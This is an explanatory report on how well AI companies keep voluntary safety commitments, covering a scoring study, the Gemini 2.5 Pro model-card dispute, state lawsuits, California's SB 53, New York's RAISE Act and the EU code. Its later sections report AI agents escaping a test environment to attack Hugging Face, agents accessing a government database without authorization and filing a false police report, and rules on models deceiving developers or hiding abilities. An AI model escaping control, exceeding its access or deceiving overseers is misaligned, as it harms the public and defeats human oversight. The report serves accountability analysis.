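The study's scoring standards were fairly strict. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

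### Results by company

The table gives the scores in the published article, rounded to whole numbers.

| Company | Made the commitments | Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
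| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

OpenAI got 25 of the 30 points. It missed the ones for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety team and helping citizens understand AI. No company got the last of these. Refusing OpenAI that point seems harsh. It had launched a $2 million fund for AI education with Microsoft, but the scorers didn't count it because the fund's stated purpose covered only AI's capabilities, while the commitment also mentions AI's nature, limitations and impact.

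Apple's score is hard to compare with the others because it had made the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents, though the July group had two months more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

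Frontier Model Forum members did better still, averaging 74.4 percent compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies. This largely overlaps with the pattern for signing dates, because every July signatory except Inflection belongs to the Forum, and Inflection scored below the September average. The study therefore gives little reason to think that signing early mattered in itself.

All six Forum members also got two points for sharing information with other companies, largely because of their membership. Without the two questions on information sharing, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of the gap has another cause. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises. But it also admits only companies that have published guidelines on managing risks, and most of its members are very large companies with the resources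 to write many documents. The scores cannot separate these explanations.

### Results by commitment

The published article omits the full score tables, but Wang and colleagues included them in a preprint. These totals come from adding up the points in those tables, with one correction to the score for protecting model weights.

| Commitment | Questions | Points awarded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
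| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| Rewarding reports of weaknesses | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Great challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |

The three questions on model weights were whether a company keeps them in a secure environment, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the first point, only Anthropic earned the second, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the third. Together, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent, and 11 earned none.

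The article's abstract also gives 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The preprint's tables show that the difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Those points raised the total to 11 of 48. The lower figure is more useful, since a company with no frontier model weights cannot show how well companies protect them.

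The overall average varies for similar reasons. It is 54 percent in the published abstract, 53.3 percent in the results section, 53 percent in the preprint's abstract and 52 percent on the journal's web page. The 53.3 percent figure equals 256 out of 480 points, including Palantir's three default points. The company scores in the same article average 52.5 percent because they leave out those three points and one more for Scale AI. These slips do not affect the main findings.

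The average also depends on the weight given to each commitment. The commitment to publish reports had seven questions and the commitment to reward people for reporting weaknesses had two, so publishing reports counted more than three times as much. When every commitment counts equally, the preprint's average falls to 49 percent and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

### Points for having nothing to watermark

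The 92 percent for marking AI-generated content is misleading. Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images. The scorers gave the other eight all four points by default, so those eight account for more than half of the points awarded in this category. Inflection got full marks, although it told the Brennan Center a few weeks after the cutoff that it had no formal watermarking system.

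There is some logic to this, since a company that makes no images has not broken a promise to mark its images. But such a company should be left out when measuring how well companies keep that promise, because it has had no occasion to keep or break it.

The companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9 percent, better than the average for any other commitment. Most of them helped lead the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for attaching information about where content came from. Apple got no points, and Stability AI missed one point, for audio.

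The default points distort the company ranking more. Four points out of 30 are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple earned from all eight commitments. In the published article, Scale AI got 11 points, or 37 percent, including four for questions that did not apply to it. Without those questions, it would have 7 points out of 26, or 27 percent. Anthropic's score would fall less, from 80 to 77 percent.

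### Disclosure and conduct

Every point depends on what a company said about itself. Suppose the fictional Birch AI secures its model weights very well but tells nobody, while the equally fictional Acme AI announces a program for detecting insider threats that consists of one part-time employee. Probably only Acme would get a point.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep commitments without publishing evidence. Only the commitment on public reports requires publication, so silence about the others is not a breach. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect weights, since that could help a thief. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could probably disclose as much with little danger. This is a fair argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the 11 companies with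 no points protected their weights badly.

Meta's score of zero for protecting weights is particularly hard to interpret because the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta published the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3. Meta would still have needed to protect them before release, but not afterward.

The scope clause causes a similar problem. The researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a deliberately small model that was not more powerful than the best existing ones, so the July text did not require Microsoft to publish a report on it. Microsoft lost points because Phi-4's documents did not cover safety evaluations or societal risks, but those gaps do not show that it broke a promise.

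Scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but in July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The study scored a different model, o1, but its method would probably have missed these problems in GPT-4o too, because a company's own report on its tests is unlikely to disclose them.

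The companies' claims about their own achievements were sometimes generous too. Meta argued that it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers rejected this because they counted only the sharing of non-public information. Salesforce cited a bounty program for cyber threats that use AI, but did not say whether the program also covered weaknesses in Salesforce's own AI.

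### Before and after the promise

A company that kept every commitment might have done the same things without them. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the companies would test their models before release anyway, and that several already published some information about their models. According to Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023, OpenAI was already doing much of what it later promised.

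The scoring method does little to separate existing practices from new ones. The researchers had their search tool look for anything a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first commitments. They also gave Scale AI and Stability AI the point for external red-teaming because both took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public testing event at DEF CON in August 2023. Neither company made the commitments until September, so the commitments could not have required them to take part.

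A better study would compare the signatories before and after July 2023, and with similar companies that never signed. Even that would be difficult, because ChatGPT's success and the threat of regulation affected nearly every AI company at the same time. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did for each one and whether they changed anything because of it. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but they would have to address whether the commitments had any effect.

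### How often the two scorers agreed

The two scorers agreed in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6 percent), which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. But two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would also agree often, so the raw figure needs a correction for chance.

To make a rough correction, assume that each scorer said yes 53.3 percent of the time, the same rate as in the final scores, and that their answers were otherwise unrelated. They would both say yes in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4 percent of cases and both say no in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8 percent. They would therefore agree 50.2 percent of the time by luck alone. The corrected figure is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most there could have been:

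(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

On this scale, 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. A score of 0.5 is "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb.

The assumption matters somewhat, because the article does not report how often each scorer first said yes. If both had first said yes only 30 percent of the time, they would have agreed by chance in 58 percent of cases, and the corrected figure would fall to about 0.42.

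The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, and one point is worth 3.3 percentage points. The researchers settled them all by discussion, but four other people might have settled some differently. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means very little, though its 21-point lead over Apple is much too large to be explained by differences in scoring.

Some of the justifications in the preprint show why there was disagreement. Amazon got no point for helping with society's greatest challenges because its services for drug development and energy management were commercial. Palantir got the point for a partnership with an energy company that used Palantir's software to support green energy. Both were business relationships, so it is hard to see why only Palantir's counted.

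One of OpenAI's points also looks doubtful. The scorers awarded it for including model issues in the company's bug bounty program, citing a company document from 2023. But Transformer reported in July 2024 that the program excluded such issues. If Transformer was right and nothing changed by December, OpenAI should lose the point, which would tie it with Anthropic.

### What journalists found in 2024

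In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for reporting weaknesses and public reports.

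One of the experts she quoted was Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan. *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), a summary on the university's website, reports that Hickok saw some good practices but thought companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI.

The two reviews used different evidence. Heikkilä relied on what companies told her and on outside researchers' comments. She could therefore learn things a company had not published, but the company could also choose what to emphasize. The later study used the same questions for every company and covered nine more companies, but it did not allow for follow-up questions.

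They mostly agree, except perhaps about public reports, which have the second-highest score in the study. The seven questions behind that score explain most of the difference. Four of them cover whether a company reported its model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. Companies earned 55 of the 64 points for these (86 percent), and all 16 described what their models could do, which software companies tend to do even without White House encouragement.

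The other three questions cover safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies earned only 17 of the 48 points on these questions, or 35 percent. Five of the 16 reported safety evaluations, and five reported the results of adversarial tests. Excluding the product descriptions, the scores fit Heikkilä's less favorable impression well.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also reviewed the commitments that month. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically keeping most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Stein-Perlman thought the three companies arguably complied anyway, because the commitment was so vague.

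He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five subjects in the red-teaming commitment. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a first step toward self-replication. In the later study, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering all five subjects.

Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Transformer that outsiders did not know what companies were testing for when they red-teamed their models, or what they had found. That information was still unavailable for the study six months later.

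### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a model card

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to everyone for free, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google called the model its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

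Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta". It noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Three months earlier, Google would have looked like one of the most reliable companies on public reporting. The scorers had given it six of the seven points for public reports, based on Gemini 1.0. That score covered an older model and could not show whether Google would do the same for the next one.

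On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Six days later, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had taken part in testing this one.

Google later published a six-page model card. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a spokesperson called it "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had gone back on its commitments. The company promised to publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version fully available. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, was unimpressed by the card, and Fortune's article describes its information on safety evaluations as "meager".

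Google's statements do not establish whether it published the card because of the criticism or had already planned to publish it then.

### The promises made in Seoul

Critics accused Google of breaking the White House commitments, a voluntary code of conduct from October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at the summit. Nine of them, including Google, had also made the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The group was therefore much more international than the White House one.

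The Seoul text contains eight commitments, grouped under risk management, accountability and transparency. Companies promise to assess severe risks before they deploy a frontier model. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep those risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. The joint recommendation and the White House commitments both lacked this second promise.

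The last two commitments matter most for Gemini. Companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other six, though they may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if revealing it would do harm disproportionate to the societal benefit. They also promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks.

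None of this clearly requires a model card on the day of a release. In January 2025, Google told the Brennan Center that the Seoul pledge committed companies to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". A company could argue that publishing its general approach is enough, without a report on each model. The critics have a stronger case about outside testers. A company that has promised to explain governments' involvement should be able to tell a reporter whether a particular government tested its model.

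In an open letter in late August 2025, a group of British lawmakers accused the AI laboratory Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". PauseAI supplied a background document with a timeline of the case. The campaigners wanted companies to answer for such failures because they thought the summits would otherwise lose their legitimacy, and they hoped the case would help pass AI laws.

In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a Google spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. If those tests had taken place by April, Google could presumably have told Fortune about them then.

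### What counts as a release

The White House text was the critics' best evidence because it included a specific promise by companies to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope".

Most of that phrase was easy to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was new, and Google had advertised it as significant. The July scope clause covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, which is usually hard to establish, but Google's benchmark claims made it difficult to argue that the model fell short. Fortune wrote that it was almost certainly in scope.

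The remaining dispute was over the word "release", which the text does not define. The critics considered the model released once anyone could use it, so to them the report was missing for weeks. Google's defense works only if "release" means the point when the company considers the model finished. By that definition, the model card came early, since the final version was not yet out.

Google's reading has some merit. A company may change a model based on what it learns from an experimental version, so a detailed report on that version could be out of date by the time most customers start using the model. The text also sets no deadline for reports, so even a critic who considers March 25 the release date cannot identify a day on which Google broke its promise.

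The risks that the reports are supposed to describe are present as soon as the public can use a model. If it can help somebody write malware, it can do so on the first day, whatever the company calls it. Google's interpretation of "release" would also let a company decide when its promise takes effect. It could label a popular model "experimental" for a year and not have to publish a report until it removed the label. The head of product had also called Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental *release*, which makes it awkward to argue that Google had not released it.

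On balance, the critics' reading was more natural. Google seems to have published late, and too little at first. That is less serious than never publishing, but still falls short of what most people would have expected from the promise. A breach is harder to prove, because the White House had not defined the word or set a date, and nobody had the authority to decide between the two readings.

Anyone with a web browser could check whether Google had kept its promise, which was not true of most of the commitments. Reporters noticed within days that the model card was missing. Google then faced bad publicity and published a short model card. Five months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also received a letter from politicians who had no power to compel it to act.

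Acme AI's longer promise would have avoided this argument, because it requires a model card on the day anyone outside the company gets access. Google might reasonably want an exception for small trials, so a few hundred invited testers could try a model before its report was ready. An exception for a model that anyone could use for free would be much harder to justify.

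## Making company promises enforceable: consumer law, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

A court could have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro if someone had sued under a general law against misleading customers, or if a legislature had written Google's promise into a statute. By late 2026, several American states had sued AI companies under general laws, and California, New York and the European Union had written some of the 2023 promises into law.

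### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the US FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces it, and states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce. A notice by the FTC (2016) summarizes the test for deception, which comes from a 1983 policy statement:

- A company makes a representation, omits something or engages in a practice.
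- This is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Its 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" as an example of a deceptive practice, which seems to help anyone trying to enforce a voluntary commitment.

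The 2022 joint recommendations would be a very weak basis for a consumer-law case. "Providers should publish usage guidelines" describes what providers ought to do. A plaintiff could argue that a company that recommends a practice implies that it follows it, and some readers probably assumed so. But a developer choosing between Cohere and AI21 Labs in 2022 was more likely to compare price and quality than safety principles. The document's one definite promise, to update the text, seems not to have been kept, but it is hard to imagine a customer buying access to a model because a list of recommendations would be revised.

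A 2023 commitment is easier to use. Suppose a hospital chooses a model from the fictional Acme AI over a rival's because Acme has promised to publish safety test results for every major release. Acme then releases a major new model without publishing the results. Acme made a clear representation, the hospital reasonably believed it, and it affected the hospital's decision. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC also presumes that express claims are material.

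The case could still fail. The FTC can act only against commercial speech, so Acme would say that a text announced at the White House was a contribution to public policy. That defense would be much weaker if Acme had repeated the promise on a page for customers. Acme could also argue that the model fell outside the scope clause or, as Google did, that it had not yet "released" the model. Most people who use a free chatbot have never heard of the White House commitments, so the promise cannot have influenced them.

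These arguments would not even arise for the vaguer commitments, such as the one to empower safety teams, because nothing in them is specific enough to be false.

### Has a regulator brought such a case?

No regulator appears to have sued a company for breaking the White House commitments, but the FTC has acted in similar cases. Companies joined Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, voluntarily, and the FTC treated false claims of following the arrangement's rules as deception. In 2024 the agency also acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

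A company that loses a deception case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might not have to pay much, because the FTC generally cannot collect a fine for a first deceptive act under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and the company can be fined if it violates that order.

States have been quicker to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the FTC had opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, but state attorneys general would not wait for federal action.

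Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that safety is "core to our mission", along with advertisements aimed at parents, and argues that ChatGPT is neither safe nor reliable. It relies only on Florida law and disclaims any federal claim. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asks the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

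### The eight state lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

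The states say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, partly through a voluntary pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfill. They presumably mean OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, about two weeks before the White House event, that it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI.

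That pledge included a number, unlike nearly everything in the White House text. A court could check the 20 percent figure against OpenAI's records, which the states can demand during the case. Materiality would be harder to establish, because few parents choose a homework helper based on how its maker allocates computing power. The pledge is more useful as one piece of evidence that OpenAI gave a misleading general impression than as a claim on its own.

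The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, it would impose a condition on development that no voluntary text of 2022 or 2023 contained.

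OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Levy also notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on social media. Consumer law claims can therefore be expensive for companies, although Meta's case concerned a different product.

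### California and the nonprofits

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI that November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

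California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This is a clearer example of a broken safety promise than most of the ChatGPT allegations, because it compares what OpenAI said about its testing with how the state says it tested. OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

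The state could also subpoena OpenAI to check its conduct, which researchers and journalists could not do. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state opened a formal investigation in August and served the subpoena in late September. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California complains that the company otherwise supplied mostly blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A subpoena helps with verification, but a company can still resist it.

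Other states had begun to investigate. A coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of tests that had led to the hack until it could run them responsibly. Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

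Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a very different case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies are developing systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control, and that these systems already break the law and cause harm. Its examples include agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

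The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits accept the companies' warnings as true, whereas California accuses OpenAI of giving false reassurance. The nonprofits' case tests whether a court will stop companies from doing what they themselves call dangerous. It would not help much against a company that failed to publish a model card. Unlike the attorney general, private parties suing under California's Unfair Competition Law also generally have to show that they lost money or property.

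Regulators can also get a binding promise from a company when it needs their cooperation. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who agreed not to oppose its corporate restructuring. One condition was that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website run by critics, says OpenAI did the bare minimum by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. But OpenAI met the deadline, and the critics could check this because the promise specified an exact act and a date.

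### Who SB 53 covers

General consumer law punishes companies for misleading people, but it does not normally require them to publish safety plans. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, does require such plans. The bill states that major developers had already adopted them voluntarily as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

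The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates.

This is easier to apply than the July 2023 scope clause, because a developer can estimate its computing power before training begins. But computing power measures danger only roughly. If the fictional Birch AI uses a more efficient method to train an equally dangerous model with half the threshold amount, SB 53 does not apply to that model.

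### The duty to follow a published framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

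The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and the precautions that follow
- whether and how outsiders assess the risks
- how the developer protects unreleased model weights
- the risks of models that the developer uses only internally

The law does not specify the thresholds, the precautions or the level of security. Suppose Acme's framework promises two weeks of red-teaming before every release. Acme would break the law by stopping after three days, but the same test would be legal if its framework had promised only three days.

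Acme may also change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore not learn about a weaker rule until after it has taken effect. In 2023, by contrast, a company could have dropped a practice without telling anyone.

Developers also have to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a model card.

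"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition would probably have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google would have struggled to show that it offered the model free to everyone mainly to evaluate it.

### False statements, incidents and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, California does not need to show that a statement would have affected a consumer's choice of product. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

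A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

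The Hugging Face attack may not have been an incident of this kind. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI could dispute whether each of these conditions was met. This may help explain why the caption of California's complaint names the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53.

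The whistleblower rules matter because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a violation or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

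SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Customers, competitors and campaign groups can only report violations.

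### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 was first prominently tested within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, which had noticed the missing commitments on Anthropic's website, said the rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without them, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

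OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

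Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

A court would have to decide whether that explanation clarified the framework or changed it. If it clarified the framework, OpenAI probably complied, provided the model lacked the autonomy. If it materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified version with a justification. Good faith might not help much, because the exception for reasonable statements does not cover breaking the framework itself.

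The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case over the model seems to have followed, so outsiders still do not know who was right. Unlike in the Gemini dispute, critics could cite a legal duty, and an official had the power to enforce it.

### New York's version

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed it in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version applies from January 1, 2027.

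The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably stricter. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Acme's long promise did not include a test result that would stop a release. The bill would have supplied one, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

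The amended act drops that prohibition. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings the cases. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports.

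### The EU's voluntary code and binding duties

The European Union has a voluntary code for AI companies and binding duties under the AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Any company offering such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on it.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the stricter European rules but not SB 53.

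The Act leaves open what "adequate" means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. SB 53 requires a report of such a breach only if it injures someone.

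A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all made the White House commitments, signed the code in 2025. France's Mistral AI also signed that year. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

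Under the Act, the Commission could not fine model developers during the first year, which ended on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

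### Which of the eight commitments are now law

The table lists the legal duty closest to each White House commitment. It includes two laws on AI-generated content: Article 50 of the AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, which covers systems with over a million monthly users. Article 50 was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, and the California law was later given the same start date.

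| 2023 commitment | Now law? | Where and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Partly | EU: models with systemic risk. California, and New York from 2027: large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Information sharing | Partly | Incident reports to government in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. No duty to tell other companies |
| Protecting model weights | Partly | EU: adequate security for models with systemic risk. California: large developers must publish and follow their own practices |
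| Rewarding reports of weaknesses | No | None of these laws requires a bounty |
| Marking AI-generated content | Mostly | EU: providers of systems that generate content, including text. California: large providers of image, video and audio systems, who must also offer a checking tool |
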